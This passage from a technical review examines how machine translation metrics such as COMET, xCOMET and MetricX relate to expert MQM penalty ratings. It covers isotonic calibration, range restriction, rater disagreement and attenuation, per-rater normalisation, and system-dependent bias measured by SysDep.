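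Juraska and colleagues first trained MetricX-24 on DA ratings and then on MQM ratings. They expected the switch to lower its Pearson correlation with DA ratings, because the two sets have different distributions, but thought it should still rank translations as well as before. Instead, its performance on DA data for eight language pairs declined quickly, and they had to mix some DA ratings back in. The MQM data covered only a few language pairs, which probably explains part of the loss.

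Juraska and colleagues trained two MetricX-25 prototypes, one only on DA ratings and the other only on MQM ratings, and tested both on MQM ratings from 2024. This comparison separates order from scale more clearly, because pairwise accuracy depends on the order of translations and the tie threshold, not on whether the two scales match. The DA network's pairwise accuracy was 50.4 percent for English–German, 68.5 for English–Spanish and 54.5 for Japanese–Chinese. The MQM network reached 54.7, 68.8 and 56.4. So DA training changes the order of translations as well as the scale, but the effect on order was tiny for English–Spanish.

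Noise in the ratings can matter more than a mismatch between scales. Freitag and colleagues found that the metrics entered in 2020 agreed better with MQM than with the ratings WMT collected that year, even though several of them had been trained on WMT's older ratings. For English–German systems, the average Pearson correlation was 0.883 with MQM and 0.539 with WMT's ratings. The metrics also agreed better with MQM on single segments.

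The large number of flawless translations flattens the curve at the good end. Flawless translations all have a penalty of 0, the lowest possible, but the metric gives them a range of scores. If nearly all translations that score above 0.9 are flawless, the expected penalty hardly changes between 0.9 and 1.0.

Longer translations are less likely to be flawless. If 70 percent of a system's sentences have no errors, and errors in different sentences are independent, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent of its five-sentence paragraphs will have none. *Penalizing Length (2025)* joined neighbouring WMT segments into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. As the blocks got longer, fewer had a penalty of 0, and the reference-free MetricX-24 predicted 0 less often too. Its predictions were also skewed compared with the human scores, but adjusting for length during training realigned the two distributions.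 A curve fitted to sentences may therefore be wrong for paragraphs.

### Flawed translations overrated, flawless ones underrated

Squared-error training pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. If a metric can't distinguish translations rated 90 from equally common ones rated 50, it scores them all 70. These scores are calibrated on the DA scale, but they are 20 points too low for the good translations and 20 points too high for the bad ones.

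This uncertainty also changes the curve on the penalty scale. Suppose that translations with DA ratings of 90, 70 and 50 have penalties of 0, 3 and 15. A translation that clearly deserves 70 has an expected penalty of 3. One that could equally well deserve 90 or 50 gets the same metric score but has an expected penalty of 7.5. The average penalty at a score of 70 therefore depends on what share of the translations with that score are uncertain in this way.

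Inconsistent raters strengthen the pull towards the average because they add variation that the network can't predict. *Remedy (2025)* cites this inconsistency as a reason to train on human preferences between translations instead of on scores. This may improve how the metric ranks translations, but a preference doesn't show how much better one translation is than another, so the resulting scores need not relate linearly to penalties either.

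Agrawal and colleagues tested whether metrics give flawless translations near-perfect scores. They rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1, counted scores of at least 0.99 as "flawless", and compared these labels with expert MQM ratings from WMT 2022 and 2023, including a set of chat messages. On the 2023 data, nine of the fifteen metrics, including BLEU, chrF, BLEURT-20 and COMET, did not give flawless translations a score of at least 0.99. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that BLEURT and COMET underrate flawless translations because both were trained on DA ratings, which agree poorly with MQM.

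xCOMET, MetricX-23, GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, a metric trained to mark error spans, did use the top of their scales. When xCOMET-XL and MetricX-23 called a translation flawless, they were usually right, but they missed many flawless ones. MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM found more of them but also passed more translations with errors. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance for every language pair. However, it runs on GPT-4, and it often found no errors in GPT-4's own translations where the experts had marked some.

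A metric like COMET can miss the 0.99 cut-off for flawless translations purely because of its scale. If COMET gave every flawless translation 0.90 and every other translation less, it would fail the test completely, even though converting 0.90 into a penalty of 0 would correct this. Conversion can't separate flawed from flawless translations if the metric gives them the same score.

### Isotonic regression

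Isotonic regression is a common way to fit a conversion function without deciding on its shape in advance. It assumes only that a higher metric score never means a lower expected human score. Among all functions $f$ that never decrease, it chooses the one that minimises

$$\sum_{j}\big(f(m_j)-h_j\big)^2$$

where $h_j$ is the human score, with penalties stored as negative numbers so that higher is better.

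The fitting procedure sorts the translations by metric score, then averages neighbouring human scores that are in the wrong order. Suppose five translations have metric scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and human scores of –10, –4, –6, –1 and 0. The third human score is lower than the second, so the procedure replaces both with their average, –5. The fitted values are then –10, –5, –5, –1 and 0, which never decrease. If an average were lower than the value to its left, the procedure would merge those as well, and continue until no neighbours were in the wrong order.

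Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, used isotonic regression to convert xCOMET scores into MQM scores. Their data were 1,177 Chinese–English segments from 2023, each translated by 15 systems. They drew 200 random samples with replacement from the rated translations, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the curves. Averaging smooths out the steps that isotonic regression produces, and the variation between the curves shows how uncertain the fit is. They also fitted a separate curve for each system, and these curves differed.

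Scatter and curvature both lower the Pearson correlation between metric and human scores, which was 0.65 for xCOMET on these data. Von Däniken and colleagues' claim that the usual correlation measures only whether the overall curve is monotonic, meaning that it never turns down, is therefore too strong. An isotonic curve can't turn down, whatever the data, so its steady rise is not evidence that the metric orders translations well. Testing that would require comparing the curve with plain averages of the human scores in narrow bands of the metric score.

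### Why rescaling cannot repair the order

Let $m_a$ and $m_b$ be the metric scores of any two translations, $a$ and $b$. A recalibration function $g$ is strictly increasing if $m_a > m_b$ always implies $g(m_a) > g(m_b)$. Such a function preserves the order of every pair, and equal scores remain equal, so the ranking of the whole list doesn't change.

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only this order, so recalibration leaves them unchanged. If a translation that reverses a dosage instruction outranked a correct one before recalibration, it will still outrank it afterward. Isotonic regression can turn different scores into ties, as it did with the second and third translations above, but it never reverses a pair.

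Changing the order requires information besides the metric score. For example, a function of metric score and text length could predict a higher penalty for a long paragraph scored 0.85 than for a short sentence scored 0.84.

Rescaling metric scores along a curve can change the order of whole systems' averages. Take the metric scores and penalties from the first example. System A produces two translations that score 1.0 and 0.7, and system B produces two that each score 0.8. A has the higher average metric score, 0.85 against 0.80. After a perfect conversion into penalties, A averages 12.5 points and B only 5, so B is better, because the average metric score understates how bad A's worse translation is.

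Two systems also changed places in von Däniken and colleagues' data. Online-W had a slightly higher average xCOMET score than ZengHuiMT (0.848 against 0.846), but after conversion its average penalty was slightly worse (4.17 against 4.14). The experts' own average penalties were 4.06 for Online-W and 4.23 for ZengHuiMT, so the conversion moved the ranking away from theirs. Von Däniken and colleagues attribute such changes to uncertainty from the resampling and from applying the curve to segments without human ratings, but the curve alone could cause them.

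### When all the translations are good

Just as a wider range of quality can raise a metric's correlation with human scores, as it may have done for COMET-22 in 2026, a narrower range lowers it. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the relation is straight and the scatter is the same everywhere, reducing the standard deviation of the human scores to a fraction $k$ of its original value changes the correlation from $r$ to

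$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

When Agrawal and colleagues removed translations with major errors from the 2023 English–German data, agreement fell both among translations of the same source and across sources. The overall rank correlation fell from 0.578 to 0.385 for COMET, from 0.708 to 0.399 for xCOMET-XXL and from 0.614 to 0.345 for GEMBA-MQM. To check whether the smaller number of translations caused the drop, they also drew random subsets of similar size from the full data. COMET's correlation on these was 0.584, close to the 0.578 on the full data. In the 2022 English–German data, the drop was smaller, from 0.497 to 0.392 for COMET-22.

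The Galen study provides more recent evidence, using translations by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the expository work, where the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 4.8, COMET's Pearson correlation with those scores was –0.07. On the work about drugs, which included the failed passages, the standard deviation was 26.2 and the correlation was 0.62. The correlation for BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in the translation and the reference, rose from –0.10 to 0.85. None of the seven metrics had a correlation above 0.13 on the expository work.

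Range restriction is enough to explain COMET's result. With $r = 0.62$ and $k = 4.8/26.2 \approx 0.18$, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.14 for the expository work. With 30 translations, the observed correlation of –0.07 is compatible with true values from about –0.42 to 0.30, and the real uncertainty is greater because the translations come from only ten passages. So the data don't show that COMET is worse at scoring good translations than bad ones, or that it can rank the good ones.

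In Deviyani and Diaz's test, metrics detected deleted and swapped words most reliably in good translations, so they are not simply insensitive to changes there. But two good translations usually differ in subtler ways than a missing word, and experts often give both the same penalty. Correlations may therefore fall as translation systems improve, even if the metrics remain just as accurate.

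## How much human raters disagree, and what that does to the correlation

Some of the scatter around the curve comes from the raters, because two experts often give the same translation different penalties. A metric sees only the texts, so it can't predict how a particular rater will differ from the others, which limits how high its correlation can be. But some kinds of disagreement can ruin a calibration without lowering the correlation.

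### Severity, scale and judgement

One rater may be harsher than another on every translation, which is a difference in severity. One may spread penalties over a wider range, which is a difference in scale. And two raters may disagree about a particular error, for instance whether a clumsy phrase counts as one at all, which is a difference in judgement. If $q_i$ is the part of translation $i$'s penalty on which raters agree, rater $r$'s penalty is

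$$h_{ri} = a_r + b_r\,(q_i + e_{ri})$$

where $a_r$ stands for severity, $b_r$ for scale and $e_{ri}$ for the rater's own judgement of that translation.

Suppose a metric gives three translations scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one rater gives them penalties of 4, 5 and 6. The table compares this rater with three others who score the same translations. Each correlation is between the metric's scores and a rater's penalties, with the sign reversed as usual.

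| | Penalties | Correlation within this rater | Correlation when pooled with the first rater | Extra penalty per 0.1 drop in metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Harsher rater | 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Rater with a wider scale | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Rater with different judgement | 5, 3, 7 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 |

Raters can differ in severity, scale and judgement. Within one rater's scores, only judgement lowers the correlation, because shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change a Pearson correlation. When scores from several raters are pooled, all three differences lower it. In a calibration, differences in scale change the slope of the line, and differences in severity move the whole line up or down. Differences in judgement don't change the slope on average, provided they are unrelated to the metric's scores. But the slope will change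 if, for example, a rater is unusually strict about style and the metric is sensitive to fluency.

Saldías and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each rater, so differences in harshness between raters can't explain the low correlations. They could well explain why the slopes differed. In MQM, harsher raters also tend to spread their scores more widely, because everyone gives a flawless translation 0. A rater who marks as major what others mark as minor raises only the penalties of flawed translations, which increases both the average penalty and the spread. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, suspected this pattern after inspecting nearly 140,000 segment ratings of WMT 2022 translations. Raters who had scored the same items often had quite different distributions of penalties, though they apparently hadn't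 misunderstood the task.

How much this matters depends on the statistic. For most of the 2023 and 2024 MQM data, WMT had one rater score all the translations of a source. A rater's severity then cancels out in pairwise accuracy and PDP, which compare only translations of the same source. Scale doesn't cancel out in PDP, so raters with a wide spread have more influence. Dilanni and Deutsch acknowledge that PDP assumes similar spreads. Both severity and scale affect pooled Pearson. For English–Spanish in 2024, WMT didn't assign raters by source, so a harsh rater could reverse the order of two translations of the same sentence.

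### How noise lowers a correlation

Statisticians call the effect of noisy scores on a correlation attenuation. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_m\,\rho_h}$$

Here $\rho_m$ and $\rho_h$ are the reliabilities of the metric and human scores. A reliability is the correlation between two independent sets of scores of the same kind, such as two equally consistent raters' scores for the same translations. The true correlation $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation noiseless scores would have. An ordinary learned metric gives the same input the same score every time, so $\rho_m = 1$ and only $\rho_h$ matters.

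If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, half of the variance in each rater's scores is shared. A perfect measure of that shared part would correlate with either rater at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. A metric that correlates with the shared part at 0.6 would correlate with either rater at only 0.42.

Averaging several raters helps because their individual judgements partly cancel out. The reliability of an average of $k$ raters is

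$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and three raters, this gives 0.75, and the same metric's correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.52. A metric therefore looks worse on data with one rating per segment than on data with three, even if it is equally good on both.

Published figures for agreement between MQM raters vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports a segment-level Cohen's kappa of 0.208 for the 2020 English–German ratings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa in its original form counts only exact matches, so two raters who give penalties of 5 and 6 count as disagreeing as much as two who give 0 and 25. Kappa can therefore be low even when the Pearson correlation is fairly high, so it can't be used as the reliability in the formula.

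WMT's three rounds of expert ratings from 2023 provide more suitable numbers. Dilanni and Deutsch report pooled Pearson correlations between the first round and the other two of 0.656 and 0.722 for English–German, and 0.572 and 0.611 for Chinese–English. These average about 0.69 and 0.59, so a perfect measure of the shared judgement could reach correlations of at most about 0.83 and 0.77.

This lets us roughly divide up the English–German variance. With a reliability of 0.69, about 31 percent of the variance in the first round's penalties is specific to individual raters. COMET's correlation with that round was 0.432, so a straight line through its scores accounts for 19 percent. The remaining 50 percent is variance that the raters share but the line misses, either because COMET makes mistakes or because the relation is curved. For the best metric, an ensemble of xCOMET models with a correlation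 of 0.695, the line accounts for 48 percent and the remainder is only 21 percent. Rater disagreement therefore makes up about 38 percent of the variance that COMET leaves unexplained, and about 60 percent of what the xCOMET ensemble leaves unexplained.

These percentages depend on raters' errors being independent. If all the raters overlook the same mistranslation, their mistake counts as part of the true score. A few unusable translations can also raise the correlation between raters, just as they raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. The 0.69 can't be applied to the 2022 study, where each correlation covered one rater and one system. If two raters' penalties for a single system correlated at 0.5, COMET's 0.349 in that study would correspond to a true correlation of 0.49, which is still loose.

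### Metrics that rank above human raters

If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, a metric with a true correlation of 0.8 will correlate at 0.57 with either rater. It agrees with each rater more than they agree with each other because its scores don't contain the individual noise that a second rater's do. So a metric can outrank a human rater without being as good as the raters' combined judgement.

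In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) found many such cases in WMT data. They treated one set of MQM ratings as correct, then ranked the other human ratings alongside the metrics. Agreement looks too high if the same person contributes to both sides, so they used only segments that they could divide among entirely separate groups of raters. The table shows pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, in percent, for a metric from the leading group and the human ratings. The last column covers methods in which raters give an overall score, including ESA.

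| | Leading metric | Other MQM ratings | Ratings by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | BLEURT-20, 51.7 | 58.9, 56.8 | 49.4, 47.0 |
| Chinese–English, 2020 | BLEURT-0.2, 50.6 | 55.7, 52.8 | 46.8, 43.9 |
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-23, 59.3 | 61.1, 55.6 | 46.0 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | MetricX-23, 48.4 | 47.6, 47.1 | 36.3 |
| English–German, 2023 | MetricX-23, reference-free, 62.5 | 58.4, 57.7, 46.7 | 49.7, 46.8, 46.7 |
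| Chinese–English, 2023 | xCOMET ensemble, 54.6 | 52.9, 51.7 | 39.4 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | MetricX-24, 69.2 | – | 63.8 |

The other MQM raters clearly outperformed the metrics only in 2020, and the raters who used other methods trailed the leading metric every time. Human ratings did better in comparisons of whole systems, where they often shared the top group with the best metrics.

Proietti and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to claim that metrics match humans. Pairwise accuracy favours continuous scores, while human scores are discrete. The 2023 English–German comparison covers only 145 segments, and when used to rank systems, most of its human ratings fell in the same group as BLEU, which suggests that some of them were poor. In the 2024 data, the translation-only sentinel was more accurate than the ESA raters even though it can't check meaning, which suggests that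 the translations may have been too similar in quality. A metric that outranks a rater may also simply have learned the scoring habits of the people whose ratings count as correct.

Dilanni and Deutsch blame the statistic, because the later rounds of human ratings from 2023 ranked higher under PDP than under accuracy. They argue that human re-ratings should rank highest under a good statistic, because people judge translations better than metrics do. That is a reasonable way to choose a statistic, but the resulting ranking is not evidence that people are better, because the choice assumed they were. Even under PDP, the xCOMET ensemble (0.477) ranked above the second round of human ratings (0.431, in fifth place) for Chinese–English. The comparison with Proietti and colleagues is also inexact, because the same pool of raters produced all three rounds, although no one rated the same translation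 twice.

Attenuation explains part of the result, whether or not the metric is better than the raters. In the pooled Chinese–English data, the xCOMET ensemble had a correlation of 0.650 with the first round of human ratings, higher than either later round had. By the attenuation formula, one rater's scores have a correlation of 0.77 with the judgement that the raters share, and the average of three raters' scores has 0.90. Dividing 0.650 by 0.77 gives about 0.85 for the ensemble, so on these data it matched the shared judgement better than one expert did, but less well than the average of three. Because these correlations are pooled, they are weak evidence of how well the ensemble or the raters can choose between two translations of the same text.

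### Predicting one rater from the others

A metric that measures the shared judgement well can still mispredict the average penalty a new rater will give. Saldías and colleagues measured rater disagreement by predicting each rater's average from the other two raters of the same segments. The table shows the average error of these predictions in penalty points, along with each rater's own average from Freitag and colleagues, assuming that both papers number the raters the same way.

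| | English–German, average penalty | English–German, miss | Chinese–English, average penalty | Chinese–English, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.69 | 0.13 | 4.43 | 0.37 |
| Rater 2 | 1.79 | 0.22 | 4.51 | 0.60 |
| Rater 3 | 2.45 | 0.47 | 5.29 | 0.38 |
| Rater 4 | 2.27 | 0.32 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Rater 5 | 1.98 | 0.14 | 6.27 | 1.40 |
| Rater 6 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 5.76 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 1.99 | 0.27 | 4.96 | 0.83 |

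The Chinese–English miss of 0.83 points is as large as the gap between the best and worst machine systems in those data, which averaged 5.03 and 5.85. Random noise can't explain much of it, because each average covers about 1,000 segments. The two largest misses were for the most lenient and the harshest rater, so differences in severity are the likely cause. A metric calibrated perfectly to the other raters would have missed by just as much.

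A low average penalty doesn't by itself show that a rater is lenient, because raters scored different segments and some segments are harder to translate or to rate. The first English–German rater gave the lowest average penalty but was the easiest to predict, so the other two raters must also have been mild on that rater's segments, probably because the texts were easier.

Raters also differ in what they penalise. Freitag and colleagues found that the second English–German rater marked relatively few accuracy errors but often marked awkward style, while the sixth hardly used the style category. A single multiplier for each rater can't correct such differences, because the right correction depends on the kind of error in each translation.

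Saldías and colleagues note that fewer than 10 percent of a rater's own ratings (about 70 segments for English–German and 100 for Chinese–English) predict that rater's average better than the other raters' scores on every segment do.

Raters agree more on how systems rank than on the average scores they give. Riley and colleagues compared how pairs of raters ranked systems on all the documents that both had scored. Kendall's correlation averaged 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese, so two raters ordered about 85 and 93 percent of system pairs alike, ignoring ties. On single documents, the correlations were only 0.40 and 0.29. Thus, even when a change of raters would make a predicted penalty useless, the ratings can still show which system is better.

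Metrics can also adapt to individual raters. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark errors in a translation after showing it one rater's marks on other systems' translations of the same source. Its F1 for finding errors was 54 percent higher than xCOMET's on the 2023 data and 119 percent higher on the 2024 data. Using extra rounds of ratings by different people, they concluded that the metric had adapted to the rater as well as to the test set, so some of its advantage would disappear with a new rater. They studied error marking rather than score conversion, but a conversion function fitted to one person's penalties would have the same weakness.

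### Normalising each rater's scores

Researchers often try to remove differences between raters by converting each rater's penalties into z-scores:

$$z_{ri} = \frac{h_{ri}-\bar h_r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar h_r$ and $s_r$ are the average and standard deviation of rater $r$'s penalties. Standardizing removes differences between raters in severity and scale, but not differences in judgement. It can therefore raise a pooled correlation, but it can't change the correlation within one rater.

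Riley and colleagues tested normalisation by simulating repeated studies from their 2022 ratings. They measured how often a second study gave the same order for every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first. Z-scores gave more stable results than raw penalties, but the gain was modest when raters had equal workloads and each rater scored all the systems' translations of a document. The gain was much larger when a few raters did most of the rating, or when different raters scored different systems' translations of the same document. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly and place more emphasis on how raters are assigned. For English–German, giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the stability compared with unrestricted assignment.

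Normalising each rater's scores can remove real differences in quality along with differences in strictness. If two equally strict raters score different documents, and one gives an easy set an average penalty of 1 while the other gives a hard set an average of 5, both end up with an average z-score of 0. WMT standardised its older 0 to 100 ratings for each rater, although systems were not all rated on the same documents. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, argued that WMT's rating procedures had departed so far from their original statistical assumptions that the system rankings were in doubt.

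Z-scores are even less suitable for predicting penalties. A metric calibrated to them might predict that a translation is half a standard deviation worse than the rater's average. That means a penalty of 3.5 for a rater with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, but 8 for a rater with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 6. Converting the prediction into points requires the new rater's average, which Saldías and colleagues were trying to estimate.

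Reducing differences in judgement requires a change in how raters work. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had raters revise error marks made by themselves, another rater or an automatic system, without telling them which. Revision lets raters mark errors they overlooked. But raters who start from the same marks may also agree more simply because they leave those marks in place, so higher agreement after revision doesn't necessarily mean the scores are more accurate.

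Having all raters score the same set of translations can show whether low scores come from harsh raters or hard texts. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used such a set to compare translations between English and 14 other languages, scored from 1 to 5 for meaning. Besides their own language pair, all the raters scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a human reference. If a rater averaged 3.2 on this set and the agreed average was 3.0, the rater would be 0.2 too lenient, and 0.2 would be subtracted from all of that rater's scores. Licht and colleagues computed one such shift for each language pair rather than for each rater.

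The shift raised the correlation between average human scores and BLEU from 0.797 to 0.854. Also correcting the scale, using the scores of human translations as a second fixed point, gave 0.839. BLEU is a poor standard for comparing languages, so these figures are only weak evidence that the corrected scores are more accurate. The method also assumes that people are equally strict when comparing two English sentences and when comparing a translation with its source.

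Subtracting a constant from a harsh rater's penalties would not work well for MQM, because subtracting 0.8, for example, would give flawless translations an impossible penalty of –0.8. Multiplying the penalties by a constant keeps zero at zero, and Riley and colleagues tested a version that gives all raters the same average. If all raters scored a shared set of translations, their penalties on that set could determine the constant. WMT's 2023 data already include such a set of 270 Chinese–English translations, scored by all eight raters, but they come from only 18 source segments.

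## When the same metric score means different quality for different systems

A calibration can fail when the translation system changes, just as it can when the raters change. Saldías and colleagues saw in their plots that the slope relating COMET scores to penalties varied between systems, but they didn't measure how much this matters for a system's average. Von Däniken and colleagues did, using the isotonic curves they had fitted to xCOMET scores. An xCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average penalty of 5.2 for a Chinese–English translation by Lan-BridgeMT, the best system according to the raters, and 10.2 for one by NLLB-Greedy, the worst.

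### What a metric ranking assumes

Let $p_k(m)$ be the share of system $k$'s translations that have metric score $m$, and let $f_k(m)$ be the average penalty that raters give to those translations. The system's average penalty is then

$$H_k = \sum_m p_k(m)\,f_k(m)$$

The formula groups the translations by metric score, takes the average penalty at each score, $f_k$, and weights it by how often that score occurs, $p_k$. It holds for any metric. But the metric supplies only $p_k$, and the curve $f_k$ has to come from human ratings. Anyone who ranks systems by metric scores alone normally assumes that all the systems share the same curve.

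Suppose that a metric scores 60 percent of a system's translations at 0.9 and the other 40 percent at 0.7, and that raters give these two groups average penalties of 1 and 6. The system's average penalty is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.0. A second system has the same metric scores, but raters give its two groups average penalties of 2 and 10, so its average penalty is 5.2. The two systems still tie on the metric, with an average score of 0.82 each.

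To measure such differences, von Däniken and colleagues fit one more curve, $f_G$, to the translations of all the systems together. The expected deviation of system $k$ is the average difference between its own curve and this shared one. With penalties as positive numbers,

$$\text{ED}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f_k(m_{kj}) - f_G(m_{kj})\big)$$

where $m_{kj}$ is the metric score of the system's $j$-th translation. This equals the system's true average penalty minus the average that the shared curve predicts, so a positive deviation means that the metric overrates the system. In the example, the shared curve gives 1.5 points at a score of 0.9 and 8 points at 0.7. It predicts 4.1 for both systems, and their deviations are –1.1 and 1.1.

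The system dependence score, SysDep, is the largest deviation minus the smallest, which is 2.2 points here. It describes the worst case, a comparison between the most overrated system and the most underrated one.

### How NLLB-Greedy gained three places

The table shows seven of the 15 Chinese–English systems from 2023, and both ranks are among all 15. Each of the seven has the same rank by predicted penalty as by average xCOMET score.

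| | Rank by raters | Rank by xCOMET | Average xCOMET score | Average penalty from raters | Penalty predicted by the shared curve | Expected deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | 1 | 2 | 0.889 | 2.100 | 2.920 | –0.820 |
| GPT4-5shot | 2 | 1 | 0.893 | 2.305 | 2.800 | –0.494 |
| ONLINE-A | 6 | 8 | 0.856 | 3.785 | 3.812 | –0.027 |
| ONLINE-M | 12 | 15 | 0.820 | 5.433 | 4.907 | 0.526 |
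| ANVITA | 13 | 13 | 0.830 | 6.078 | 4.602 | 1.475 |
| NLLB-MBR-BLEU | 14 | 14 | 0.825 | 6.360 | 4.726 | 1.634 |
| NLLB-Greedy | 15 | 12 | 0.831 | 6.574 | 4.578 | 1.996 |

The deviations range from –0.820 to 1.996, so xCOMET's SysDep is 2.816 points. This is larger than the difference between the third-best and the twelfth-best system in the raters' ranking.

Two systems change places in the ranking when the difference between their deviations is larger than the gap between their true averages. Raters put ONLINE-M 1.141 points ahead of NLLB-Greedy, but xCOMET overrates NLLB-Greedy by 1.470 points more than it overrates ONLINE-M, so the predicted penalties put NLLB-Greedy ahead by 0.329. Raters also put ANVITA and NLLB-MBR-BLEU ahead of NLLB-Greedy, by 0.496 and 0.214 points. The differences in deviation for those pairs were larger, at 0.521 and 0.362, so they reversed too, and NLLB-Greedy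 rose three places in total.

A system can also drop in the ranking even when its own score is accurate. ONLINE-A has the smallest deviation of any system but falls from sixth to eighth because xCOMET overrates the two systems just below it.

The 15 deviations average 0.38, although they should average about zero on the data used to fit the shared curve. This is probably because raters scored only 1,177 of the 1,976 segments, while the predicted averages cover all of them, and the unrated segments seem to have been easier. This shifts all the systems by similar amounts, so it should have little effect on the spread.

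### Noise or favouritism

Von Däniken and colleagues compare a metric with system dependence (SysDep) to a measuring stick whose length changes with the object being measured. The comparison doesn't fully fit, because a metric can have a high SysDep without favouring any system.

Suppose two systems have true average penalties of 2 and 6, and the penalties of single translations scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 4. A metric estimates each penalty with an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 4, and treats both systems identically. If it gives a translation by the better system a penalty of 6, the best estimate of the true penalty is 4, because a score so far above that system's average is probably partly error. For the weaker system, a score of 6 is average, and the best estimate is 6. The curve relating metric score to expected true penalty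 therefore differs between the systems. A straight line fitted to both systems predicts averages of 2.89 and 5.11, which gives a SysDep of 1.78, even though the metric's own averages are exactly right.

Noise of this kind makes good systems look underrated and bad ones overrated, as in the xCOMET data. The two best systems have the most negative deviations, and the three worst have the largest positive ones. The raters' averages span 4.47 points, but the predicted averages span only 2.11. However, random error would average out over so many segments, so it can't explain why NLLB-Greedy overtook ONLINE-M, and some of the difference must be real bias.

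The results for other metrics also suggest that SysDep largely reflects how weakly a metric agrees with raters on single segments. The table gives SysDep in penalty points for some WMT 2023 metrics. The last row, calculated from the raters' averages, shows the difference between the best and the worst system.

| | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-QE-c | 2.82 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
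| GEMBA-MQM | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| xCOMET ensemble | 2.83 | 1.53 | 2.82 |
| CometKiwi | 3.84 | 1.95 | 3.02 |
| BLEURT-20 | 3.68 | 1.66 | 3.35 |
| COMET | 4.29 | 1.64 | 3.35 |
| chrF | 8.11 | 1.92 | 4.29 |
| BLEU | 9.02 | 2.06 | 4.23 |
| Random-sysname | 9.97 | 2.52 | 4.53 |
| Range of human averages | 10.50 | 2.46 | 4.47 |

Random-sysname ignores the translation and gives each system a fixed score based on its name, plus random noise. A metric with no information has a flat shared curve that predicts the same penalty for every system, so its SysDep is about equal to the range of the human averages. Random-sysname comes close to that value in all three language pairs, and chrF and BLEU are hardly better for Chinese–English. SysDep is therefore easier to interpret as a share of the range. That share is 35 percent for GEMBA-MQM on Chinese–English, 63 percent for the xCOMET ensemble and 75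 percent for COMET.

SysDep can have little to do with how well a metric ranks systems. For English–German, GEMBA-MQM put all 12 systems in the same order as the raters did, yet its SysDep was 2.57 points.

A deviation causes the same calibration error whether it comes from noise or favouritism. Converting NLLB-Greedy's xCOMET scores with the shared curve gives a predicted penalty of 4.6, but the raters' average is 6.6. The error would probably be slightly larger for a new system, because the shared curve was fitted partly to NLLB-Greedy's own ratings.

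### Does a system's deviation stay the same?

A fixed correction for each system would work if xCOMET overrated that system by the same amount in every language pair. The two NLLB systems, which use the same open translation model but choose the output differently, come closest to this. xCOMET overrates both in all three language pairs, by 0.87 to 2.00 points. But it underrates Lan-BridgeMT by 0.82 points for Chinese–English, scores it correctly for English–German, and overrates it by 0.97 points for Hebrew–English, where raters ranked it last. A correction learned on Chinese–English would therefore increase the error for Hebrew–English.

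The deviation also depends on the metric. For English–German, xCOMET overrates NLLB-Greedy by 1.14 points, while GEMBA-MQM underrates it by 0.14.

Some of these deviations could be due to chance. To check, von Däniken and colleagues randomly split each system's ratings in half ten times. They then calculated SysDep as if the 20 halves were 20 different systems. Any spread between halves of the same system's output is due to chance. For Chinese–English, the largest split-half value for any metric was 1.14, below the smallest SysDep for the real systems, 1.58. For Hebrew–English, the figures were 0.96 and 1.21.

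The English–German result is less clear. Raters had scored only 460 segments per system, and for GEMBA-MQM the halves reached 2.89, more than its real SysDep of 2.57. The test is strict, since half a sample is noisier than a whole one and each figure is the worst case among the systems. But the result leaves open whether the best metrics have any system dependence on these data.

SysDep has other weaknesses. It depends entirely on two systems, and adding a system to an otherwise unchanged comparison can only increase it or leave it the same. Removing the three weakest Chinese–English systems while keeping the same shared curve would reduce xCOMET's spread from 2.82 points to 1.35. All the data come from one year of WMT, and von Däniken and colleagues call for larger samples and more domains.

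In a later paper, *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz also ran their test with damaged translations separately for each system. Every metric's accuracy differed significantly between systems, and the ranking of the metrics changed from one system to the next. Because the test used no human ratings, it can't show how many penalty points these differences are worth.

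### Different errors behind the same score

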